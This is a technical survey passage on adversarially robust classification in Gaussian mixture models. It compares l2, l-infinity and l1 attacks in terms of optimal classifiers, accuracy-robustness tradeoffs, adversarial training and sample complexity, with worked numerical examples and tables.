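The ℓ2 case becomes less simple when one class is more common than the other. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, worked out the best classifier for unit noise and an ℓ2 budget below ‖μ‖₂. Let ρ be the share of examples labelled +1. The best classifier is still linear and its weights still point along μ, but its threshold depends on the budget. It predicts +1 when

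x·μ/‖μ‖₂ > ln((1 − ρ)/ρ) / (2(‖μ‖₂ − ε)).

The left side is the position of the input along the line through the two class centres. If the classes are equally common, the logarithm is zero, so the threshold is zero for every ε. Otherwise the threshold moves further towards the centre of the rarer class as ε grows. The attack has the same effect as bringing the class centres closer together, so an input provides less evidence about its label and the best classifier relies more on how common each class is.

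Their example uses ‖μ‖₂ = 1, ρ = 0.2 and ε = 0.5. The best threshold is ln(4)/2, about 0.69, without an attack. Under attack it doubles to 1.39, which is beyond the rarer class's centre at 1. Their formulas give the following risks.

| Classifier | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.69, best without an attack | 11.2% | 20.8% |
| Threshold 1.39, best under attack | 13.7% | 18.6% |
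| Always predict the common class | 20% | 20% |

Under attack, the classifier with the lowest standard risk does worse than one that always predicts the same class. The best robust classifier improves on that constant prediction by only 1.4 percentage points, and its loss of accuracy falls mostly on the rarer class. Without an attack, the robust classifier recognises 35% of that class, compared with 62% for the classifier with the lower threshold, a difference that can't be seen from the overall risk alone.

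Dobriban and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to prove that no nonlinear classifier does better. A classifier divides the space into a region where it predicts +1 and a region where it predicts −1. Under an ℓ2 adversary, it misclassifies an example labelled +1 if the example lies in the −1 region or within ε of it. The adversary in effect expands each region by ε in every direction, so a good classifier has regions that gain little probability when expanded. By the inequality, a half-space gains the least of all sets with the same Gaussian probability.

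In any classifier, we can replace the −1 region with a half-space that has the same probability under the +1 cloud and whose boundary is perpendicular to μ. We can replace the +1 region in the same way, matching its probability under the −1 cloud. Neither replacement raises the error under attack. The two half-spaces leave no gap of unclassified points between them. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result on hypothesis tests, which implies that the −1 half-space contains at least as much of the −1 cloud as any other region with the same probability under the +1 cloud. If the half-spaces overlap, shrinking them until they just meet reduces the errors. We then only have to choose a threshold on a line, which is an ordinary classification problem with centres at ±(‖μ‖₂ − ε).

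The linear classifier from this argument is at least as good as the original in both standard and adversarial risk. Thresholds between 0.69 and 1.39 therefore give the best possible tradeoffs between the two risks in the example. No neural network can have a lower standard risk than a linear classifier in this range with the same adversarial risk.

### Does the ℓ∞ result cover nonlinear classifiers?

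An ℓ∞ ball contains the ℓ2 ball of the same radius, so expanding a region by an ℓ∞ budget adds at least as much to it as expanding it by an equal ℓ2 budget. For a half-space, the two expansions are the same only if its boundary is perpendicular to a coordinate axis. Dobriban and colleagues could therefore extend their ℓ2 theorem to ℓ∞ for all classifiers only when μ has a single non-zero entry. For a general μ, they proved the weaker result that the best linear classifier has the soft-thresholded weights w and predicts +1 when w·x > ln((1 − ρ)/ρ)/2.

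For equally common classes, the distance-to-ball theorem shows that no nonlinear classifier does better. The fixed-shift argument extends this to unbalanced classes. If the adversary shifts every example by z* towards the other class, the clouds are centred at ±w, and the rule above is the best among all classifiers for those clouds. The rule makes no more errors when the adversary can choose a different perturbation for each example, because z* is already the worst perturbation for w. So the rule is optimal among all classifiers for ℓ∞, and for every other ℓq norm with its own z*. Dobriban and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether optimal-transport techniques could handle unbalanced classes, but the lower bound from shifted means does not require balanced classes, and they use it for a problem with three classes. For ℓ2, the isoperimetric proof has the further advantage of controlling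 both risks at once.

In the three-class problem, the centres lie on a line and the classifier assigns the middle class the slab between two parallel hyperplanes. If the slab is thinner than 2ε, every point in it is within ε of another class's region, so an ℓ2 adversary can always push a middle-class example out. The best classifier of this form therefore either ignores the middle class or gives it a slab wider than 2ε. A slight change in the class proportions can make its thresholds jump.

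Suppose the centres are at −1, 0 and 1, the noise has unit variance, and the outer classes are equally common. Without an attack, the middle class gets a region once its share exceeds 23%, and the region grows gradually from zero width. With ε = 0.3, the classifier ignores the middle class until its share reaches about 41%, when its region jumps from nothing to everything between −1.37 and 1.37. Dobriban and colleagues conjecture that no other kind of classifier does better here. They have proved this when the middle class is rare enough. For other proportions, their proof covers only classifiers that either ignore the middle class or keep the outer regions more than 2ε apart.

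### One strong feature and many weak ones

Soft-thresholding discards information that would help if there were no attack. In the table above, the best classifier for an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 correctly classifies 97.7% of unperturbed data, two percentage points below the best possible accuracy. The best-known argument that robustness can reduce accuracy uses a more extreme case of the same effect.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a problem almost identical to the one Tramèr and Boneh later used for pairs of attacks. It has one strong feature, which matches the label with probability p₀ (say 95%), and d weak Gaussian features. If the weak features' mean η is about 3/√d or larger, their average predicts the label more than 99% of the time. But an ℓ∞ adversary with a budget of 2η can reverse the signs of their means, and the average then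 predicts the wrong class more than 99% of the time.

No classifier can combine the accuracy of the weak features with the robustness of the strong one. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp₀/(1 − p₀) against this adversary. When p₀ = 0.95, a classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% standard accuracy has at most 76%.

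The 19% follows from a short calculation. In 5% of unperturbed examples, the strong feature disagrees with the label and only the weak features are right. A classifier that is wrong 1% of the time overall can be wrong on at most a fifth of these. When the adversary reverses the weak features of a typical example, in which the strong feature agrees with the label, the result looks exactly like an unperturbed example of the other class whose strong feature disagrees with its label. The classifier gives that other label at least four times out of five, so it is correct on at most a fifth of the attacked typical examples, which is 19% of all examples. If it makes some of its errors elsewhere, the total is lower still. The argument also holds for nonlinear classifiers.

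The strong feature is not Gaussian, so the distance-to-ball theorem does not apply directly, but the best robust classifier follows the same rule and keeps only the feature that the adversary can't erase. In 2018, Tsipras and colleagues also found this pattern in linear classifiers for MNIST digits. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label, while the robust one gave them none. Ordinary training on the strongly correlated pixels alone also produced a robust classifier, and adding the weaker pixels back made it more accurate but less robust.

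### Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable?

In a balanced mixture with equal noise in all directions, the same classifier has both the lowest standard risk and the lowest adversarial risk under every ℓ2 attack. Robustness therefore does not by itself reduce accuracy. Bhagoji and colleagues attribute the conflict between accuracy and robustness under ℓ∞ to a mismatch between the norm that limits the adversary and the geometry of the data. People choose the norm but not the geometry, so there is no particular reason for the two to match. The conflict also arises under ℓ2 when the noise is unequal across directions or the classes are unbalanced.

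Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, found the same contrast for a different kind of adversary. They limit the root-mean-square size of its perturbations over the whole distribution, so it can leave some examples alone and move others further. For linear classifiers and unit noise, the conflict between standard and adversarial risk disappears when perturbations are measured in ℓ2. In a mixture with ten features, the conflict remained for the other norms they plotted. As with fixed budgets, this is because an ℓ2 adversary's power over a linear classifier does not depend on how the weights are spread over the features.

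More complex classifiers would not help in the Gaussian mixture, because the best robust classifier there is linear even when the learner may use any rule. They would not help in the example of Tsipras and colleagues either, because that theorem covers every classifier. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) incorrectly describes the theorem as a result about linear classifiers. Neither example fits the argument, which the paper attributes to Nakkiran, that robust training conflicts with simplicity and that accuracy suffers because the allowed classifiers are not complex enough.

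Morris and colleagues let the learner choose any decision regions and bound how far the best robust boundary lies from the boundary with the lowest standard risk. Within any bounded part of the space, this distance is at most a constant times √ε, or a constant times ε if the standard boundary is smooth enough relative to the attack norm. The bound is compatible with both theorems and holds for every norm, provided that the class densities cross cleanly at the boundary. It is useful for small budgets, but the constant depends on the data and can grow in proportion to the number of features.

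Soft-thresholding behaves the same way. In the mixture with 100 features, an ℓ∞ budget ε below 0.2 subtracts ε from every entry of μ. When ε is small, this tilts the hyperplane by an amount roughly proportional to ε. At ε = 0.1, the best robust classifier loses only about 0.1 percentage points of accuracy on unperturbed data. At ε = 0.2, it ignores all 99 weak features and loses two percentage points.

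## How does training against each norm change accuracy?

The best weights against an ℓq attack are easy to find for a learner who knows μ. A learner who has only n training examples can minimise the adversarial loss instead. For a classifier without an offset, it is

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ( yᵢ w·xᵢ − ε‖w‖_q* ).

With unlimited data from a Gaussian mixture with unit noise, both approaches give the same classifier. Weight vectors of the same length give margins with the same spread. Among these vectors, a decreasing loss is therefore smallest for the one with the largest average robust margin, w·μ − ε‖w‖_q*, which points in the direction μ − z*. *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis, 2020) proved the ℓ2 case for budgets up to ‖μ‖₂.

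ℓ2 training therefore costs no standard accuracy when data are unlimited, while training in other norms usually does. Suppose the entries of μ are independent Gaussian draws, scaled so that ‖μ‖₂ = 1. The best possible standard accuracy is then Φ(1), or 84.1%. ℓ∞ training lowers it to 83.0% with a budget of 0.5/√d and to 79.3% with a budget of 1/√d. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves a similar contrast for linear transformers, which read the training examples as part of their input. With unlimited data, they lose a fixed amount of standard accuracy if the attack changes the direction of the best weights, and nothing otherwise.

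With limited data, adversarial training can even raise standard accuracy, depending on the norm, the budget and the sample ratio α = n/d.

### A penalty inside the loss

The term ε‖w‖_q* looks like a regulariser, but it sits inside the loss. An ordinary regulariser sits outside:

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ( yᵢ w·xᵢ ) + λ‖w‖_q*.

An outside penalty grows with the size of the weights, however well the classifier does. With the hinge loss, the inside penalty adds ε‖w‖_q* to an example's loss only if the example's robust margin is below 1, so it disappears once every robust margin exceeds 1.

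Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, described the difference exactly for the exponential loss, e^(−margin). If some classifier keeps every training example further than ε from its hyperplane, adversarial training has no finite solution, because scaling up the weights pushes the loss towards zero. Otherwise it has a finite solution, and an outside penalty on the same norm gives the same weights for a suitable λ.

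With the exponential loss, an attack multiplies every example's loss by the same factor, e^(ε‖w‖_q*). Minimising the adversarial loss is therefore the same as minimising log L(w) + ε‖w‖_q*, where L is the ordinary training loss. Setting the gradient to zero shows that this matches minimising L(w) + λ‖w‖_q* with λ equal to ε times L at the solution, so λ depends on the data as well as on the chosen ε. With the logistic loss, the attack also changes how much each example counts relative to the others, so the match is no longer exact.

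Both cases occur in a one-feature example with two training inputs that equal 1 and 3 when multiplied by their labels. At ε = 0.5, the adversarial loss falls towards zero as the weight grows. At ε = 1.5, the loss is smallest at a weight of 0.55, and a penalty added outside the loss gives the same weight when λ = 0.58. At ε = 2, the average of the two inputs, the best weight is zero.

### What an outside penalty protects against

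Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, showed that an outside penalty also corresponds to an adversary, but one with a single budget for the whole training set. They proved that, if no hyperplane separates the training data, minimising

c‖w‖_q* + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))

is the same as minimising the worst total hinge loss over all perturbations with Σᵢ‖δᵢ‖_q ≤ c.

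The proof bounds the adversary's gain from above and below. Using a share of the budget on one example raises that example's hinge loss by at most the same share of c‖w‖_q*, so the total loss can rise by at most c‖w‖_q*. Since the data are not separable, every classifier misclassifies at least one example. That example's hinge loss is already positive, so the adversary can use the whole budget on it and raise the total loss by exactly c‖w‖_q*.

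The second half of the argument fails on separable data. If all margins are 3 and the adversary can lower one of them by 1, the hinge loss stays at zero, but the penalty outside the loss is still positive. The penalised loss is then only an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

Adversarial training gives every example its own perturbation budget. If each of n examples may move by c, the perturbations can add up to nc, which Xu and colleagues consider too pessimistic for noise that is not chosen to mislead the classifier. They use this pessimism to explain why ordinary regularised classifiers often did better than robust ones on noisy data. Their objection is weaker when adversarial training is used for security, because an adversary who attacks each test input separately does have a new budget each time.

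### When can a classifier separate the data robustly?

Training data are robustly separable if one weight vector w gives every example a positive robust margin, that is, yᵢ w·xᵢ > ε‖w‖_q* for all i. Equivalently, some w with a dual norm of at most 1/ε gives every example a standard margin yᵢ w·xᵢ above 1. A larger budget ε lowers this limit.

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi proved that, for Gaussian mixtures with n and d growing together, separability changes abruptly at a threshold sample ratio α*. Below α*, the data are robustly separable with probability approaching 1. Above it, this probability approaches 0. With ℓ2 attacks and unit noise, write c for the cosine of the angle between w and μ, and set ε = ε₀‖μ‖₂. Their threshold is then

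α* = max over c of (1 − c²) / E[ max(0, ‖μ‖₂(ε₀ − c) + g)² ],

where g is a standard normal variable. The denominator is the average squared shortfall in the robust margin, for a unit weight vector that has not adapted to the noise in the training set. To remove the shortfalls, the learner must bend w towards that noise, using the part of w perpendicular to μ. This part has squared length 1 − c². More examples mean more shortfalls to remove, and more features give the learner more ways to remove them.

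For ‖μ‖₂ = 1, the threshold is 3.70 training examples per feature without an attack, 1.51 at ε₀ = 0.5 and 0.72 at ε₀ = 1. With 400 features, that is about 1,480, 600 and 290 training examples. If μ = 0, the labels are unrelated to the inputs, and the threshold without an attack is 2.

For other norms, the dual norm also limits how far w can bend. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi take the set of perpendicular components that keep ‖w‖_q* at or below 1/ε and measure its spherical width. This is how far the set extends in a random direction, on average. The squared width takes the place of the numerator above. A larger budget shrinks the set, which lowers the threshold. (Their general theorem prints a minimum where its examples and proof require a maximum.)

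The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ thresholds can be compared without calculating widths. Since ‖w‖₁ is at most √d‖w‖₂, any data separable under an ℓ2 budget of ε₀ are also separable under an ℓ∞ budget of ε₀/√d, so at these budgets the ℓ∞ threshold is at least as high as the ℓ2 threshold.

### Three numbers and a comparison theorem

In the earlier formula for the Gaussian mixture with unit noise, standard and robust accuracy depend on w only through w·μ, ‖w‖₂ and ‖w‖_q*. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi show that, after suitable scaling, all three converge to fixed values as n and d grow. They find these values by solving a min-max problem with a few scalar unknowns instead of a training problem with d weights.

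The main tool in the analysis is the convex Gaussian min-max theorem, which extends an inequality that Gordon published in 1988. The first step is to rewrite training as a min-max problem, in which the weights w minimize the objective and a second vector u, with one entry per training example, maximizes it by putting weight on examples that w fits badly. The noise in the training set forms an n by d matrix Z of independent normal entries, and it affects the problem only through the product u·Zw.

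Under the theorem, ‖w‖₂ g·u + ‖u‖₂ h·w can replace this product, where g is a list of n independent normal numbers and h a list of d. With 800 examples and 400 features, 1,200 random numbers replace 320,000. Both expressions assign a random value to every pair (u, w), and the correlations between pairs are similar in the two expressions. Gordon's inequality uses this similarity to bound the value of one min-max problem by that of the other. Because the objective is convex in w and concave in u, a bound in the opposite direction also holds. In the limit, the two problems therefore have the same value, and their solutions have the same lengths and angles. In the simpler problem, sums over g and h converge to averages, which leaves only the scalar unknowns.

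For ℓ2 attacks, one can rotate the coordinates until μ lies along an axis, so only the length of μ affects the result. Rotation does not preserve the other ℓq norms, so for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks the result also depends on how the entries of μ are distributed.

Later work found that a few summary numbers are enough in other models too. Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) needed three in the teacher model: the overlap between the learned and true weights, the ℓ2 norm of the learned weights, and their dual norm. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) gave an exact description for data with several types of feature, some easier to attack than others. Vilucchio and colleagues (2026) covered learners whose features are transformations of hidden variables, so there can be more features than the labels require. They found that extra features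 can increase overall robustness, but the effect depends on the sample ratio and the measure of robustness.

### Why ℓ2 training leaves the classifier unchanged on separable data

On robustly separable data the weights grow forever during training, but their direction settles. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi use earlier results on gradient descent to show that it approaches the direction of the solution to

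minimise ‖w‖₂ subject to yᵢ w·xᵢ − ε‖w‖_q* ≥ 1 for every i.

Training with a perturbation budget of ε = 0 gives the ordinary maximum-margin classifier. Under ℓ2 attacks, the classifier's direction is the same for every ε that leaves the data separable.

To prove this, write w = sv, where v has Euclidean length 1 and s > 0 is the length of w. Let m(v) be the smallest value of yᵢ v·xᵢ over the training set. Since ‖w‖₂ = s, the constraints reduce to

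s(m(v) − ε) ≥ 1.

For a given direction v, the shortest permitted weight vector has length 1/(m(v) − ε). This length is smallest when m(v) is largest, and the direction that maximises m(v) does not depend on ε. If γ is the largest value of m(v), the attack only lengthens w from 1/γ to 1/(γ − ε), so the classifier stays the same. The proof requires no assumptions about the distribution of the data.

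For other norms, the learner maximises m(v) − ε‖v‖_q*, giving up some Euclidean margin for a smaller dual norm. Geometrically, the learned weights point along the shortest line from the attack ball to the convex hull of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. The best weights for a known μ likewise point along the shortest line from the ball to μ. When the ball is round, its radius affects the length of the line but not its direction.

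Suppose the training inputs, multiplied by their labels, are (2, 1) and (5, 2). Training without an attack gives weights in the ratio 2 to 1, and so does ℓ2 training with any ε below √5. ℓ∞ training changes the ratio to 3 to 1 at ε = 0.5 and sets the second weight to zero at ε = 1. ℓ1 training makes the two weights equal at ε = 1.

ℓ2 training does still change the result if training stops early. Li and colleagues and *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) both show that ordinary gradient descent can approach the maximum-margin direction far more slowly than adversarial training does.

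### The accuracy curves for ℓ2, ℓ∞ and ℓ1

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi's formulas closely matched their simulations for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations. The simulations used 400 features and averaged 100 trials per point. They drew the entries of μ from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1/400, so ‖μ‖₂ was close to 1. The training and test budgets were both ε₀‖μ‖_q for ℓ1 and ℓ2. For ℓ∞, both were ε₀/√d, because the largest entry of μ, multiplied by √d, keeps growing with d.

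With ℓ2 training, standard accuracy stays constant while the data are robustly separable and rises once they no longer are. The table gives values for ‖μ‖₂ = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Sample ratio α | ℓ2 budget at which separability ends | Standard accuracy below that budget | Limit of standard accuracy at large budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.29 | 68.0% | 71.8% |
| 1 | 0.77 | 70.2% | 76.0% |
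| 2 | 0.33 | 71.8% | 79.3% |
| 3 | 0.11 | 72.6% | 80.7% |

Robust accuracy under ℓ2 attacks falls throughout because the test attack also gets stronger. At α = 2, for instance, a budget of 0.3 reduces accuracy from 71.8% to 60.9%.

ℓ∞ training lowers standard accuracy while the data are robustly separable. Beyond that point standard accuracy rises, reaches a peak and falls again, and the budget at the peak depends on α. Robust accuracy declines almost linearly at first. At some sample ratios it then rises for a while, even though the test attack is getting stronger, because the training budget is growing as well.

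ℓ1 training follows much the same pattern as ℓ∞ training. Gradient descent was extremely slow here, because the gradient of the largest absolute weight has only one non-zero entry, so Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi used a convex-optimisation package instead. At α = 0.5, the data stayed robustly separable over the whole range of ℓ1 and ℓ∞ budgets they tested, and standard accuracy only fell.

### Where the curves end

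A short argument explains why the curves for the three norms end so differently. Let x̄ be the average of the training inputs after multiplying each by its label. The average robust margin on the training set is then w·x̄ − ε‖w‖_q*. Because the loss is convex, the average loss is at least the loss at this average margin. Weights can therefore do better than w = 0 only if

w·x̄ / ‖w‖_q* > ε.

The left side is at most ‖x̄‖_q. Once the budget reaches ‖x̄‖_q, training returns zero weights, which makes the classifier useless. As the budget approaches ‖x̄‖_q from below, the learned weights must approach the direction that maximizes the left side.

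| Training norm | Weights approached at the largest usable budget | Standard accuracy there, for α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | proportional to x̄ | 79.3% |
| ℓ1 | equal in size, with the signs of x̄ | 74.3% |
| ℓ∞ | one non-zero weight, where x̄ has its largest entry | about 55% with 400 features |

Training against each of the three norms starts from the maximum-margin classifier, which has a standard accuracy of 71.8%. ℓ2 training ends at the averaging classifier, w = x̄, which is the most accurate rule learnable from the data when the entries of μ are independent Gaussian draws. It raises standard accuracy by correcting the maximum-margin classifier's excessive dependence on the examples nearest its hyperplane. A strong outside penalty on ‖w‖₂² also leads to the averaging classifier, so this gain does not require an adversary. ℓ∞ training ends at a classifier that uses a single feature,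 which works poorly when the evidence is spread over 400 features. It would work much better if μ had one dominant entry.

Averaging is a useful baseline because it needs no adversarial training. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi compared the two methods. Against ℓ2 attacks, averaging had higher robust accuracy, though the two were mostly close. Against ℓ∞ attacks, adversarial training was better once the budget passed a level that depended on α.

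Against ℓ1 attacks, the robust accuracy of averaging falls to zero as the number of features d grows, because its largest weight keeps growing relative to a typical one. Adversarial training avoids this by limiting the largest weight. With 400 features, α = 2 and ε₀ = 0.5, averaging correctly classifies about 33% of attacked examples, while a classifier with equal-sized weights that have the signs of x̄ correctly classifies about 60%.

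### More data, and a different training budget

Taheri and colleagues studied the same question independently in 2020. They added a small penalty on ‖w‖₂² and derived exact limits for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training, both for Gaussian mixtures and for a model in which a hidden weight vector determines the labels. They also allowed correlated features. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi extended their analysis to unequal noise only when μ is an eigenvector of the noise covariance, but they proved the separability threshold, which Taheri and colleagues only conjectured.

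Taheri and colleagues tested ℓ∞ training with the hinge loss on 200 features. At very small sample ratios, standard accuracy was the same for every training budget they tried. Adversarial training improved standard accuracy at larger ratios but reduced it at very large ones.

The result for small ratios is compatible with the decline that Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi found on separable data, although the two seem to conflict. With few examples and many features, the maximum-margin hyperplane lies far from every training point, so a fixed perturbation budget hardly changes the solution. Very large samples approach the case of unlimited data, where ℓ∞ training discards weak features that would help on unperturbed inputs.

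In both studies, more data per feature always improved both standard and robust accuracy. Double descent, in which test error rises and then falls again as the number of features per example increases, did not occur in either study. It does occur with adversarial training in linear regression with squared error.

The best training budget often differs from the budget expected at test time. For ℓ∞ test budgets of 0.5/√d and 0.9/√d, Taheri and colleagues found that the best training budget was usually larger than the test budget, especially when data were scarce. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi found that the best training budget falls as α grows.

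They reach a similar conclusion for a learner who expects no attack and wants only standard accuracy. Training with any ℓ2 budget large enough to make the data non-separable gives higher accuracy than ordinary training. An ℓ∞ budget must also be large enough to do this, but the gain disappears if the budget is too much larger.

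## How do the data and computation needed depend on the norm?

In a Gaussian mixture, one training example can be enough to learn a classifier with high standard accuracy, but an ℓ∞ adversary still defeats that classifier. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that the number of examples needed to resist this adversary grows roughly as √d. Resisting an ℓ2 adversary with the same numerical budget takes almost no extra data. If the two budgets are instead the same fraction of the class centre's size, each measured in its own norm, resisting either adversary takes about the same amount of data. The known results on computation distinguish ℓ∞ from other norms more sharply.

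### One example or √d examples

Schmidt and colleagues place the class centres at ±μ with ‖μ‖₂ = √d, so a typical entry of μ has size 1. The noise is independent across coordinates, and its standard deviation σ is at most a small constant times d^(1/4). The learner uses the averaging classifier, which for a single example is w = yx.

With high probability, one example gives a standard risk of at most 1%. It also gives an adversarial risk of at most 1% for ℓ∞ budgets up to ¼d^(−1/4). For larger budgets, up to 1/4, a constant times ε²√d examples are enough. The lower bound assumes that σ equals a constant times d^(1/4) and that the entries of μ are independent standard normal draws. Any learner with fewer than a constant times

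ε²√d / log d

examples then has an expected adversarial risk of almost 50%. The lower bound covers nonlinear classifiers too, and apart from constants only the factor log d separates it from the upper bound.

The √d comes from many small estimation errors. With n examples, each weight equals the true μ_i plus an error of standard deviation σ/√n. In w·μ these errors have random signs and mostly cancel, so the mean margin stays close to d. The ℓ1 norm adds up their absolute values. When the errors are much larger than the entries of μ, ‖w‖₁ is about 0.80dσ/√n, and the mean robust margin is positive only if

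n > 0.64 ε²σ².

Since σ² is proportional to √d, so is the required n.

For example, take a million features, entries of μ equal to ±1, and σ = 15.8, which is half of d^(1/4). The averaging classifier trained on a single example has a standard risk of about 0.003%, but its adversarial risk under an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.25 is nearly 100%.

| Attack | Budget ε | Examples that averaging needs for a risk below 1% |
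|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| ℓ1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.25 | 15 |
| ℓ2 | 250 | 23 |

In the last row, the ℓ2 adversary's budget is a quarter of ‖μ‖₂, just as the ℓ∞ budget is a quarter of the largest entry of μ. Averaging again does worst against ℓ1 attacks, needing about 700 examples when the budget is a quarter of ‖μ‖₁. A learner who keeps only the signs of the averages needs about 34, but this works so well only because the entries of μ all have the same size.

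### The lower bound in other norms

Schmidt and colleagues proved their bound for ℓ∞ and left other norms open, but the main step of their proof also works for other norms. After seeing the training data, a learner's best guess for μ is a shrunken version of the sample average. An adversary who subtracts this guess from the inputs labelled +1 and adds it to those labelled −1 makes the two classes look identical to anyone who knows only the training data. If the guess lies within the attack ball, no learner can have an expected adversarial risk below 50%.

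The guess behaves like a vector of d independent normal entries multiplied by √(n/(σ² + n)). Its largest entry exceeds a typical one by a factor of about √(2 log d), which is where the logarithm in the ℓ∞ bound comes from. Its Euclidean length is almost exactly √d times the multiplier. For an ℓ2 budget of κ√d the learner therefore needs at least

n = σ²κ²/(1 − κ²)

examples, with no logarithm. In the example above, κ = 1/4 and the bound is 17, close to the 23 with which averaging succeeds. So the factor of √d comes from a budget that is a fixed fraction of the class centre, and it appears under ℓ2 as well as ℓ∞. The choice of norm makes the difference only when the two budgets are numerically equal.

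The adversary in this argument adds the same perturbation to every input in a class and doesn't need to see the classifier. The same bound therefore applies without an adversary if the class centres shift by up to ε between training and testing.

### A data model in which only linear classifiers pay

Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose coordinates are all +1 or −1. Each coordinate matches its class's pattern with probability 1/2 + τ, where τ is about d^(−1/4). One example is again enough for a standard risk of 1%. To resist ℓ∞ attacks with budget ε below 3τ, a linear classifier needs at least a constant times ε²d/log d examples. When ε is near 3τ, ε² is about 1/√d, so the classifier again needs at least about √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor.

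A nonlinear rule needs only one example. It rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 before applying the linear classifier, and the rounding undoes every ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 1. In experiments from 2018, a similar rounding layer also reduced the data that neural networks needed on the nearly black-and-white MNIST digits, but it made no significant difference on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10.

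On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues trained a network that resisted ℓ∞ attacks on almost all its training images but only 47% of test images. They took this as evidence that the dataset may be too small to train standard networks robustly. Defences have since reached 67.8% in the evaluation by Scionis and colleagues.

### The adversarial signal-to-noise ratio

*Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) covers every ℓq norm with q ≥ 1 in a single theorem. It builds on the distance-to-ball theorem of Bhagoji and colleagues. Its adversarial signal-to-noise ratio, r, is twice the distance D in that theorem, so r measures how far apart the two class centres remain after the adversary moves them as close together as its budget allows.

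Their learner estimates μ and the noise covariance from the data, finds the nearest point of the attack ball to the estimated μ, and builds the weights as if the estimates were exact. The excess risk is the learner's adversarial risk minus the lowest possible one. Dan and colleagues prove that it is at most of order

e^(−r²/8) · r · d/n,

and that no learner can do better than e^(−r²/8) · d/n in the worst case, up to factors that matter less than the exponential. The norm enters only through r.

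The proof of the lower bound uses the same fixed shift as the distance-to-ball theorem. The shift turns the adversarial problem into an ordinary classification problem, for which a lower bound was already known. Every ordinary problem can be obtained this way from some adversarial one, so robust learning can't be easier than standard learning at the same signal-to-noise ratio.

The ratio r can differ greatly between mixtures that are equally easy to classify without an attack. In an example from the paper, the noise has unit variance and the ℓ∞ budget is 6/√d. Every entry of the class centre μ is 6/√d in the first mixture, while μ has a single non-zero entry of 6 in the second. Both centres have Euclidean length 6. The adversary can cancel the first centre completely, so r = 0 and every classifier has a risk of 50%. For the second, r is 12 − 12/√d, and the lowest adversarial risk approaches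 one in a billion as d grows. Under an ℓ2 attack with budget ε, both mixtures have the same r, because r is 2(‖μ‖₂ − ε) when the noise has unit variance.

With the same unit noise, an ℓ2 attack multiplies the excess risk by about e^(ε‖μ‖₂ − ε²/2). (The paper prints the general version of this exponent with its sign reversed.) This factor is at most a constant if ε is at most a constant divided by ‖μ‖₂, but it is a power of d if ε is about (log d)/‖μ‖₂.

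The table applies the bounds to the earlier mixture with μ = (2, 0.2, …, 0.2) and 100 features. Because the excess risk is proportional to 1/n, the last column also shows roughly how many times more data the learner needs to reach the same excess risk.

| Attack | Budget ε | Signal-to-noise ratio r | Lowest adversarial risk | Factor on the excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 5.6 | 0.2% | 1 |
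| ℓ2 | 0.5 | 4.6 | 1.0% | 3.6 |
| ℓ1 | 1 | 4.5 | 1.3% | 4.5 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.1 | 4.3 | 1.6% | 5.4 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 3.4 | 4.5% | 13 |

These factors apply to the hardest mixture with a given r and omit constants, so they are only a guide for any particular μ.

The d/n rate is compatible with the √d of Schmidt and colleagues because the two results describe different stages of learning. Dan and colleagues' learner inverts the estimated covariance matrix, which requires more examples than features, and their bound describes how quickly the remaining excess risk shrinks. Schmidt and colleagues ask when a learner with far fewer examples than features first becomes robust. Their averaging classifier generally doesn't reach zero excess risk even with unlimited data, because it converges to w = μ. Dan and colleagues compared the two methods in a simulation with 50 features and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. For μ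 = (1.1, 0.1, …, 0.1), the best possible adversarial risk is 15.9%, but averaging levels off at 19.9%.

### Data with a gap between the classes

Gaussian classes overlap, so some error is unavoidable. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2021) studies the case where some linear classifier makes no errors, even under attack. If the data's Euclidean diameter is at most a fixed multiple of its Euclidean margin, the maximum-margin classifier has an expected standard risk of order 1/n, regardless of the number of features.

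Robustness requires much more data. For every learning algorithm and every number of examples n, there is a distribution of this kind on which the expected adversarial risk is at least a constant times d/n, where d is the number of features. The theorem holds for every ℓq attack with q > 1, including ℓ2 and ℓ∞, but not for ℓ1. With 1,000 features, a learner may need on the order of 1,000 times as many examples to reach a given adversarial risk as to reach the same standard risk.

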